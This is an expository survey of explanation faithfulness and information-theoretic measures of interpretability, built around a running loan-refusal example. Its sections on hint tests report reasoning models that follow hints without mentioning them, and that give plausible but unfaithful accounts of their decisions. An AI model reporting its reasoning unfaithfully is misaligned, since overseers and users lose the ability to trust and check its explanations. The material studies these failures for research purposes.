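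The reasoning a language model writes before answering is another possible cause of its answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between explanatory faithfulness, which is whether such text reflects how the model decided, and causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the text. Only reasoning that comes before the answer can be causally faithful. A refusal letter written after the decision did not cause the refusal, but it can still describe the cause accurately.

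### Faithful and convincing are different things

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Like Lipton, they warn that a text generator trained on people's explanations can sound convincing without describing what the model did. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge reads a program's reason for predicting that a defendant will reoffend and takes it to be the real one.

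They conclude that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. People cannot see the model's reasoning, and if they already understood it they wouldn't need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Applicants would probably rate "refused for low income" highly, because many people expect salary to matter. The argument is slightly too strong, because an investigator who has the lender's rule can tell that the letter citing low income is false, and the applicant still needs a letter. Ratings are worthless as evidence of faithfulness when the raters have only the explanation to go on.

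Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the idea that an explanation is faithful because it helps people do their jobs. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more persuasive than the punctuation and would make better decisions, although every highlight misdescribes how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg hold models that designers call inherently interpretable, the kind Rudin favours, to the same standard. Researchers once treated attention, the weights that some language models assign to the words in their input, as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on that.

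Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests that researchers were actually using. Each assumption fails for some easily imagined lender.

| Assumption | Test that relies on it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | Explain two models that make the same decisions. If the explanations differ, the method fails. | If every applicant with high debt also had a low income, and vice versa, a debt rule and an income rule would make the same decisions. |
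| Prediction: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar | Change the input slightly without altering the decision. If the explanation changes, the method fails. | A lender refuses anyone who owes over $10,000 or earns under $20,000. One applicant owes $10,001 and earns $20,001. Another owes $9,999 and earns $19,999. It refuses both, for different reasons. |
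| Linearity: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Erase the parts that the explanation ranks highest and expect the decision to change. | The same lender refuses someone who owes $15,000 and earns $15,000. Erasing either figure leaves the refusal in place. |

A correct explanation can fail a standard test if the test relies on a false assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse the assumptions behind these tests. They want researchers to rate how faithful a method is instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful.

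### Two studies of heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects this learning should change.

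The simplest maps show gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output. These maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. On maps from two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were scrambled, but the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any classifier, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

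In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

A letter-writing program that read the application but never consulted the lender's rule would fail in the same way, because scrambling the rule would not change its letters. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

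*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed some of the failures, arguing that the results depend on the images used. Its experiments combined two objects in one picture and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures, so this kind of check gave no reason to prefer plain gradients. Researchers have still kept using the original tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to systems that locate objects in a picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied weight randomisation to a new type of image classifier and found that the maps changed a lot. It concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which is more than the test can show.

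Researchers also score heat maps by intervention, and the lead author of the 2018 definitions helped to show how fragile the scores can be. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained one network to sort small colour photographs into ten classes and drew heat maps for 10,000 test images with four methods. They included an edge detector for comparison. One of the scores they examined deletes pixels in order of their supposed relevance and records how far the classifier's confidence falls:

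score = average over images of [1/(L + 1)] × Σ [f(x) − f(xₖ)], for k = 1 to L.

Here f(x) is the confidence in the top class for the intact image, xₖ is the image after k deletions, and L is the number of deletions. If the map is right, deleting the most relevant pixels first should sharply reduce confidence, while deleting the least relevant first should barely affect it.

Deleting the most relevant pixels first and deleting the least relevant pixels first gave opposite rankings of the methods. The edge detector was among the best when the least relevant pixels were deleted first, although it uses no information about the network. The top method on the most-relevant-first score also changed when the researchers replaced deleted pixels with random colours instead of the dataset's average colour.

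The scores also ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the rankings were identical on every image, and 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict. The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything under 0.65 as unreliable. For a different score, which removes one pixel at a time and correlates the effect with the relevance the method assigned to that pixel, alpha never exceeded 0.18.

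The study used a single network and a single dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable. They recommend using several scores and finding out why they differ. The problem arises partly because a tester who deletes part of an input must choose what to put in its place. Painting over an edge with the average colour lowers its contrast but leaves the edge visible, and it may create a picture unlike any the network was trained on. Removing the income from a loan application is just as ambiguous. The tester could leave the box blank, enter zero or enter the average salary, and the model might respond differently to each. Changing "low income" to "adequate income" avoids the problem because it specifies the replacement.

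### Hints that a model follows but doesn't mention

Language models can explain themselves in words, which makes omissions easier to spot. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. As Li and colleagues describe the set-up, the experimenter adds a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, it is a cause of that answer, and a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it.

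The models' explanations often left out the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites that study as finding that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 39 percent of the time. Li and colleagues summarise the same study as finding that no model would ever report using a hint, which is hard to reconcile with the 39 percent figure.

*Lie to Me* repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, which acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its earlier figure. The paper attributes the gap to differences in the hints, the model version and the criteria for what counts as acknowledging a hint. A single percentage from a hint test is hard to interpret without those details. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that relied on social pressure, such as pressure to agree with the user, and most likely to acknowledge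 hints that involved breaking rules.

The result also depends on which text the reader sees. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' working but about 28.6 percent of their final answers, so an applicant who receives only the final answer would miss most of them. The working may be improving, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention influential cues significantly more often than other language models do.

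Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests stop working as models improve, which they call the vanishing signal problem. More capable models follow fewer bad hints, leaving fewer cases in which to check whether they disclose the hint's influence. If a weak model follows 300 hints out of 1,000 and a strong one follows five, the strong model's disclosure rate would be calculated from only five cases. The paper quotes Anthropic as writing in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful.

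Changing something the model ought to respond to avoids this difficulty. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Under the stated principle, the car should stay on course in both versions, so the principle can't be the whole reason for the model's choices. However, the main experiments took only one answer to each question, and ruling out chance for this reversal would require repeated runs.

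### Unnecessary mentions

Hint tests penalise an explanation for leaving out a real cause but not for naming a false one. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on such a test by repeating its entire input as the explanation. A lender could also get a perfect score by printing every field of the application on every letter.

Their 2025 remedy, adapted from a 2024 test by Siegel and others, tests whether the words that influence a model's decisions tend to be the ones its explanations mention. The experimenter makes many small changes to the input, typically by inserting a word. For each change, I is 1 if the decision changes and 0 otherwise, and E is 1 if the model's new explanation includes the inserted word and 0 otherwise. The score, called phi-CCT, is the correlation between E and I. Its name combines the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between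 two yes-or-no variables, with the "correlational counterfactual test" of 2024.

Suppose an investigator makes 100 changes to debt and 100 changes to income. Every change to debt reverses the loan model's decision, and no change to income does. The investigator can then use the same method to distinguish three styles of letter.

| What the letters mention | Real causes mentioned | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|
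| Debt only | 100% | 1 |
| Debt and income, always | 100% | 0 |
| Income only | 0% | −1 |

In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, a language model judged whether a description of an older man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. It first assigned a 99.8 percent probability to "neutral", meaning that the text did not settle the matter. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it assigned 93.8 percent to "yes". Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not "greyish". Few people would have guessed that this word mattered, so experimenters need to change the text and measure the effect rather than rely on what seems relevant.

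The correlation has a weakness of its own. Let t be the share of influential changes that the explanations mention, f the share of uninfluential ones that they mention, and k the ratio of influential to uninfluential changes. Then

phi-CCT = √k (t − f) / √[(tk + f)((1 − t)k + 1 − f)].

If letters mention 80 percent of the changes that matter and 20 percent of those that do not, the score is 0.60 when the two kinds of change are equally common and 0.31 when only one change in 20 matters. Two testers can therefore give equally good explanations different scores by choosing different changes. Siegel and colleagues propose a second measure, F-AUROC, that does not depend on how common the influential changes are. To compute it, testers request explanations at several levels of detail and measure how well mentions separate the influential changes from the rest.

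Another problem is that the method counts an explanation as mentioning the inserted word even if it does so only to deny the word's influence. The method would therefore lower the score of a letter that truthfully stated "your income played no part".

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger and more capable ones were more faithful on every measure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to rewrite an input so that their answer would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. But *Lie to Me* found no strong linear relation between size and disclosure of hints, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models, so a buyer can't infer from a model's size that its explanations are faithful.

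### Training a model to report causes

Developers can also train models on the scores that intervention tests give to explanations. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning an inserted word that had changed their answer and for leaving out one that had not. The inserted word had changed the answer in half of the training cases, so that a model would gain no advantage from always mentioning the word or never mentioning it.

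The explanations improved considerably from phi-CCT scores close to zero for both models. With random words as the insertions, the scores rose to 0.536 for one model and 0.404 for the other. With opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they rose to 0.664 and 0.607. But learning about one kind of insertion barely helped with the other, and the explanations got shorter.

Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, but their explanations still failed to name the influential word. A lender's model could similarly give correct answers to "Would a higher income have changed this?" and still write misleading letters.

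Even in the successful training, some of the improvement may have come from changed decisions rather than more accurate explanations. The researchers recorded only once, before training began, which insertions influenced the model's decisions, so the model may have partly learned to make decisions that fit the old records.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) masked each word of an input in turn, found the word whose masking most reduced the model's confidence in its answer, and trained the model to name that word. They then tested whether removing the word the model named reversed its decision. On sentiment analysis, the larger of two models passed this test 25.5 percent of the time after training, up from 14 percent. Training on one style of explanation also improved others, such as rewriting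 a sentence to reverse the decision. But the models were small and fairly old, some combinations of task and style got worse, and the training examples themselves passed the test less than half the time.

Li and colleagues trained language models to describe causes inside a network. They first used established methods to find what activation patterns represent, what a patch changes, and what removing a hint from the input changes. They then taught the models to state these results in words. For the last two tasks, they studied Qwen3-8B. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that were entirely correct.

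| Model giving the description | Result of a patch | Result of removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 percent of cases, but the true figure was about half. After training, Qwen described itself better than a similar-sized model from another family described it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, where a model can use information about its own workings that an outside model lacks.

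Li and colleagues acknowledge that training changes the model. The descriptions concern Qwen before training, but a slightly different network produces them. If its behaviour has changed, the descriptions may be accurate only for the earlier version.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a model's explanations match its current behaviour or repeat the answers it was trained on. They trained a model on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised it for behaving differently from before, but its behaviour still changed somewhat. In cases where the old explanation no longer fitted, the model correctly described its new behaviour 79 percent of the time on a task with hints, 82 percent when judging who was in the wrong in a personal story, and 63 percent when refusing requests, although its training had supplied only the old answers. Without the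 penalty, its behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

Patching gave some evidence of why this happens. The correlation between an activation's effect on the answer and its effect on the explanation was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without it. This suggests that the explanation in the model trained with the penalty had come to draw on the same internal computation as the answer.

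The training explanations had to be mostly right about the model as it changed, though not perfect. When Guo and colleagues controlled the error rate, the effect appeared once about 70 percent of the explanations fitted the model's current behaviour, and it collapsed at 60 percent. In another experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense questions while learning to explain a different task. It could then explain its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5 percent of the time, although it had seen no explanations of them.

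These results are encouraging for anyone who has to keep explanations accurate while a developer updates a model, but the set-up was narrow. Each model learned to explain one type of cue, and the question always named the cue. Guo and colleagues asked, in effect, "If the hint were removed, how would the answer change?" An applicant who asks why the lender refused doesn't name a factor, so the model has to find the relevant one itself.

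### Randomness, wording and unnatural inputs

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that altering the input is an unsuitable way to test language models' explanations of themselves. They raise one objection to each of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions.

They object to the model assumption because a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the intervention. Running the model repeatedly solves much of this problem and shows how much of a poor result randomness can explain. Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times and calculated the highest possible score, given this randomness, on their measure of how far explanations help other models predict the answers. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6 percent out of a possible 77.8 percent, and gemma-3-27B-it scored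 34.9 percent out of a possible 91.0 percent. Most of the shortfall from 100 percent therefore had some source other than randomness.

The objection to the prediction assumption is that language models react to trivial details. Removing a comma can change an answer, so inputs that look the same to a person may not be similar for the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues want testers to measure this sensitivity separately. Testers can make harmless edits, such as rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, and count how often the answer changes. An effect of raising an applicant's income is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the effect of moving a comma. Mayne and colleagues also varied the wording of their prompts and reached the same conclusions.

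An explanation should account for a model's sensitivity to commas. If a comma changed a loan decision, it was one of the causes, and "refused for high debt" is at best an incomplete explanation. A faithful letter would need to include the fact that the decision was close enough for a comma to change it.

Asking a model for an explanation can change its answer. Cheah and colleagues avoided this by generating the decision first, in a separate session, and then asking the model to explain it.

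The objection to the linearity assumption concerns what happens when a tester removes words. A model may still predict that a review is positive after the tester removes every positive word, because it falls back on what it already knows. It may also refuse to answer when the text is mangled. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that the first result can count against an explanation that credited the positive words, because a prediction that stays the same without them was not truly based on them. But the redundant lender shows that this inference isn't always safe, since the lender can still refuse when either of its two real reasons is removed.

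More natural changes make the problem less severe. Cheah and colleagues generated several insertions for each text and had a language model pick the most natural one. Mayne and colleagues found that an earlier method of editing records produced medically inconsistent patients, so their main experiments compared real records instead, such as those of two patients who differed in at most two features.

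Real records have drawbacks too. When two patients differ in both age and cholesterol, a tester can't attribute a difference in their diagnoses to either factor. Suitable pairs may also be scarce, because the factors a tester most needs to separate usually occur together, as high debt and low income do among the lender's applicants.

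## Calculate how much information an explanation gives a particular agent

Changing an application and rerunning the model can show that "refused for high debt" is true, but not how much a reader learns from the letter. A branch manager who had seen the applicant's debt and knew the rule would learn nothing, while a stranger might learn a lot. Information theory measures that difference in units called bits.

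### Uncertainty in bits

An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise when it happens. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, and an event with a one-in-eight chance carries 3. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possible outcomes:

H(Y) = Σ P(y) log₂ [1/P(y)].

The loan model refuses half of all applicants, so its decision has an entropy of 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the applicant. If that person learns that the applicant's income is low, the probability of refusal becomes 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. Learning that the income is adequate reduces the entropy by the same amount, because the probability of acceptance is then 0.9.

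Mutual information is the average fall in entropy. With E for whatever the person learns,

I(E; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | E).

Income therefore gives the debt adviser 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the decision. The adviser used income to predict 90 percent of decisions correctly, but this removed only a little over half of the uncertainty.

### What the reader already knows

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, Jung and Nardelli (2020) include the user's knowledge in the measure. They start with the features of a case, such as everything on an application form. The model's output y, the explanation e and a "user summary" u all depend on those features. The summary represents what the user understands about the case. It could be the prediction of a simpler model that the user has in mind, or a single feature, such as the spacing of the eyes in a photograph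 of a face.

Before the explanation, the user's uncertainty about the output is H(y | u). Afterwards it is H(y | u, e). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

I(e; y | u) = H(y | u) − H(y | u, e).

The loan model gives these values, in bits, for three possible explanations and three readers.

| The explanation states | Reader knows nothing about the applicant | Reader knows the income | Reader knows the debt |
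|---|---|---|---|
| Whether debt is high | 1 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Whether income is low | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether debt and income point to the same decision | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |

An agent's prior knowledge usually makes an explanation less informative, but it can also make it more informative. Suppose a lender refuses half of applicants whether or not their debt and income point to the same decision. A stranger who hears that an applicant's debt and income point to the same decision learns nothing about what the lender decided. Someone who already knows the applicant's income can use the same statement to work out whether the debt favors approval or refusal.

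All three readers in the table also know the lender's rule and how common each kind of applicant is. This matters most for the zeros in the last column. An applicant who knows their own debt but doesn't know that the decision depends on it is still uncertain, and the formula doesn't count that uncertainty unless the analyst treats the rule as unknown.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) had already used mutual information to choose explanations, but without u. For each case, the method picks a fixed number of features that together give the most information about the model's output, and it picks the same features for every reader.

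A lender with a numerical risk score shows the difference. Suppose the score is 3 × debt + 2 × missed payments + 1 × recent changes of address, where the three factors are independent, normally distributed and scaled to have a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. For normally distributed quantities like these, Jung and Nardelli's measure reduces to

½ log₂ (variance before the explanation ÷ variance after it).

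For an agent with no prior knowledge, debt gives ½ log₂(14/5) = 0.74 bits and missed payments give ½ log₂(14/10) = 0.24 bits, so debt ranks higher on the unconditional measure. An adviser who already has the debt figure gains nothing from being told it again. For this adviser, missed payments reduce the remaining variance from 5 to 1, which gives 1.16 bits.

Under both measures, the reason in a loan refusal letter gives the applicant 0 bits about the output, because they already know the decision by the time they read the reason. The applicant wanted to know something else, such as what the lender would have decided if their debt had been lower.

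### Forecasting an output without knowing its cause

Income gives 0.531 bits about a decision that it never affects, and false explanations can give even more. Suppose a lender prints "low income" on every refusal letter and "good income" on every acceptance letter, regardless of what the applicants earn. A reader who sees only the reason can always infer the decision, so the letters give a full bit, as much as truthful letters about debt would. Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted words and punctuation marks worked the same way.

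A high value of I(e; y | u) therefore shows that a suitably informed reader could predict the output from the explanation, but it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

The number changes when the quantity to be predicted is the output under an intervention. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, define causal information gain as the average fall in the entropy of Y when someone sets X to a value instead of observing it:

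I_c = H(Y) − average of H(Y | do(X = x)).

Here "do" marks an intervention, and the analyst must choose how often to set each value. In one example, warm weather raises an ice-cream shop's sales and also leads more people to wear shorts. Observing the number of people in shorts gives 0.56 bits about sales, while observing whether the shop is advertising gives 0.41. An owner who relied on mutual information would therefore try to get more people to wear shorts. But setting the number of people in shorts gives 0 bits about sales, while setting the advertising still gives 0.41.

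The loan model behaves similarly. If someone sets every applicant's income, the model still refuses half of them, so the gain is 0 bits. Setting their debt instead determines every decision, so the gain is 1 bit.

| | Bits from observing it | Bits from setting it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 0.531 | 0 |

Simoes and colleagues point out that a nonzero gain proves that X has an effect, but X can also have an effect when the gain is zero. Suppose that putting a fraud warning on every application raises a lender's refusal rate from 30 to 70 percent. The effect is large, but the decision has an entropy of 0.881 bits both before and after, so the gain is zero.

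The gain can even be negative, as Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) showed in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*. The lender that refuses anyone with high debt or a low income would refuse 55 of the same 100 applicants, so its decisions have an entropy of 0.993 bits. If somebody cleared all the debts, the lender would refuse 50, and the entropy would rise to 1 bit. The gain from this intervention is −0.007 bits, although the lender refuses five fewer people. Tests of whether a factor is a cause should therefore compare the outputs themselves rather than their entropies.

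Causal information gain measures what a factor controls. To measure instead what a letter tells a reader about causes, one can keep Jung and Nardelli's formula but replace y with the output under an intervention. For example, an applicant with high debt and a low income has just been refused a loan and wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. They think it equally likely that the lender decides by debt alone or by income alone. Their uncertainty about the actual decision is 0 bits, but their uncertainty about the decision they would have received with a higher income is 1 bit. The letter gives them that 1 bit if the lender always prints the real reason, and 0 bits if the lender prints "low income" whichever rule it uses.

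This matches what the applicant needs much better, but it still doesn't measure faithfulness. A lender might print "low income" whenever debt decided the outcome and "high debt" whenever income did. Someone who had worked out the swap would get the full bit from a false sentence. Intervention tests are still needed to check whether the sentence is true in its ordinary meaning.

Mutual information also assumes a reader who knows how the lender writes its letters and so can never be fooled, but a letter can mislead a real applicant. If "low income" makes the applicant 90 percent sure that income decides the outcome when debt actually does, their surprise on learning the truth rises from 1 bit to log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. The letter has left them 2.32 bits worse off, even though its mutual information with the answer is zero.

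### Readers with limited skill and time

Jung and Nardelli's measure also implies that if u contains the whole application, every explanation computed from the application gives 0 bits. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove the equivalent result for decisions. An ideal agent who already has the features and the model's prediction can't decide any better with an explanation computed from them. If explanations help people who already have the application, it is because people aren't ideal agents.

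In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined information in a way that accounts for the shortfall. Calculating their measure, V-information, takes four steps.

1. Choose a predictive family V, the set of prediction methods that the observer may use. Each method f takes an input x, or no input (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible outcome y. The probability that it gives to y is f[x](y).
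2. Check that the family allows the observer to ignore the input. Any forecast that a method in V can produce must also be available as a fixed forecast, whatever the input.
3. Find the smallest average surprise that any method in V can achieve, with the input and without it:
   H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ (1 / f[x](y)), and
   H_V(Y) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ (1 / f[∅](y)).
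4. Subtract: I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The minimum in step 3 is strictly an infimum, because the family may approach the lowest value without reaching it. If V contains every possible method, V-information equals mutual information. The second step guarantees that V-information is never negative, because an observer who can't use a message can ignore it.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. An observer who can only read ordinary language gets almost no information from them. Decryption adds no mutual information because, by the data processing inequality, no computation on the messages can increase their mutual information with the plans. But it greatly increases the V-information for the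 ordinary reader. Rewriting an explanation in plain words can create usable information in the same way.

Suppose the lender encodes whether debt is high as two digits, each 0 or 1, on every application file. The left digit is random, and the right digit matches it unless debt is high. A clerk who compares the digits can work out the decision, which gives the clerk 1 bit of information. If V contains only methods that use a single digit, the file gives 0 bits, because each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the decision. A colleague who replaces the digits with the words "high debt" or "debt not high" raises the V-information from 0 to 1 bit, although the words add nothing that could not be worked out from the two digits together.

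Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, combined this limit on methods with prior knowledge. If C is what the observer already knows, then

I_V(E → Y | C) = H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, E).

They estimate it by training one predictor on C and E together and another on C with a blank in place of E, then subtracting. For a reader who knows the income, this gives the correct score of 0.469 bits to the statement that debt and income point to the same decision. Comparing separate predictors trained on E alone and C alone would give 0 − 0.531 = −0.531 bits, because it penalises E for lacking what the reader already has.

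Hewitt and colleagues used the method on language models. In ELMo, an early one, comparing separate predictors suggested that usable information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next. When they conditioned on the words themselves, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. *REV* (2022) applies conditional V-information to explanations written in ordinary language. It conditions on a vacuous explanation, so it measures only what a real one adds. *RORA* (2024), another method for evaluating such explanations, builds on the same framework.

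An explanation can be informative on average and still mislead some people. *ReCEval* (2023), which scores chains of reasoning, uses pointwise V-information, which gives each case its own value. In the loan model, income would have a value of 1 − 0.152 = 0.848 bits for nine applicants in ten, and 1 − 3.322 = −2.322 bits for the tenth, whose income points to the wrong decision. The average is still 0.531 bits.

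### Improvement at a task

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, leave out bits and measure how well the agent performs. This is the earlier proposal with which Tomsett and colleagues considered their own definition compatible. A procedure that conveys information to an agent is δ-interpretable (delta-interpretable) if

error with the information ≤ δ × error without it.

The kind of agent must stay the same throughout. For instance, a linear model may change its weights in response to the information, but it can't become a neural network. In practice, δ is the ratio of the two errors, so a smaller δ is better, and 1 means no improvement.

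One example comes from a study in which 47 students judged from symptoms whether a patient had a particular disease. Guessing would be right half the time. Students who received the medical rules as a decision set, a collection of separate if-then statements, were right 97 percent of the time, so δ = 3/50 = 0.06. Those who received a decision list, whose rules have to be read in order, were right 82 percent of the time, so δ = 18/50 = 0.36.

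The comparison between the two formats is more reliable than either number, because the 50 percent is the expected score from guessing, not a score the students achieved without the rules. If they had known enough medicine to get 70 percent without the rules, the decision set's δ would have been 3/30 = 0.1. The task was also about patients, not a model's outputs, and an explanation can achieve a low δ by teaching the reader some medicine without revealing anything about how a system reached its answer.

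A δ close to 1 can still be important. A semiconductor engineer used a short list of rules to find a fault in some gas flows, and the share of wafers within specification rose from 80 to 81 percent. The share outside specification therefore fell from 20 to 19 percent, which gives a δ of 19/20 = 0.95. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that this improvement is worth a great deal of money in that industry.

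Unlike mutual information and V-information, δ can show that an explanation made the agent perform worse. One method of choosing example images for a simple digit classifier lowered its accuracy from 74.1 to 70.1 percent, which makes δ 1.15. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare a δ above 1 to a teacher who is "interpretable but bad". This phrase fits their idea that an agent has received information if its behaviour changes, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2018 definition, which requires the agent to be able to use the information.

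δ depends heavily on the cases used. The debt adviser's error fell from 50 percent to 10 percent on ordinary applicants, so the false income letters have a δ of 0.2. On applications where debt and income point to opposite decisions, the adviser is always wrong and a coin flip is wrong half the time, so δ is 2. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest testing an agent on counterfactual cases to see whether it has learned the causal structure.

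Their definition also lets the assessor choose how to count errors. Two readers can receive the same number of bits and benefit very differently because their goals differ. For example, a broker's clients pay $5 to apply for a loan that is worth $100 to them, so applying makes sense unless the chance of approval is below 5 percent. Learning a client's income moves that chance from 50 percent to either 10 or 90 percent. The broker should advise applying in either case, so the 0.531 bits gained are worth nothing. Learning the client's debt saves $5 for the half of clients whom the lender would refuse, an average of $2.50 per client. Guo and colleagues value an explanation by how much it is expected to improve a stated decision.

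### Knowledge, goals and time in one formula

The measures above suggest where the beliefs, goals and time missing from the 2018 definition of interpretability could go. What follows is a synthesis of them and not a formula that any of these papers proposes:

gain = L_V(t | u) − L_V(t | u, e).

V is the set of methods that the reader has the time and skill to carry out. L_V is the lowest average loss that any method in V can achieve when predicting or choosing the target t. The reader's goal determines t and the loss, which measures how much each kind of mistake matters. The reader's knowledge, u, appears in both terms.

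If t is the model's output, the loss is surprise in bits, and V has no limits, then the gain is Jung and Nardelli's measure. Removing u gives the quantity Chen and colleagues maximise. Keeping u but limiting V gives conditional V-information. Using a real agent's errors, and dividing instead of subtracting, gives δ.

| Measure | Knowledge | Goal | Time and skill | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
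| Mutual information, Chen and colleagues | Absent | Predict the model's output | Unlimited | Differences between readers |
| Conditional mutual information, Jung and Nardelli | The summary u | Predict the model's output | Unlimited | The work of understanding |
| Causal information gain, Simoes and colleagues | Absent, though a conditional version exists | Control an outcome | Unlimited | Any reader or explanation |
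| Conditional V-information, Hewitt and colleagues | The known variables C | Predict any chosen variable | The family V | The effort of learning a method |
| δ, Dhurandhar and colleagues | Implicit in the error beforehand | Any task and loss | The agent's fixed class | Why performance changed |

For the refused applicant described earlier, u would be their finances, one previous refusal and a belief that salary determines the decision. The target t would be the lender's decision after each possible change, which is either paying off the debt or taking a second job. The loss would be 1 for choosing the wrong change and 0 for choosing the right one. V would contain whatever such a person could work out from the letter alone in ten minutes.

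Time is the hardest of a reader's limits to represent in V-information. Hewitt and colleagues point out that V-information measures how well the best method in the family V performs, not how many examples it takes to learn a good one. A reader may be able to use an explanation perfectly after a month's practice but not understand it in the first ten minutes. The assessor therefore has to define V by only what the reader can do by the deadline.

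### Estimates for real people

These quantities can't be observed directly, and u is particularly hard to obtain. Jung and Nardelli's algorithm needs the user to supply a summary of every training case. It then looks for the few features that, combined with that summary, best predict the model's output. They demonstrated it on the task of predicting a pixel's brightness from its neighbours in an aerial photograph of Helsinki. The demonstration needed no users because they used the neighbours' average brightness for u, which a person experienced with images might consider.

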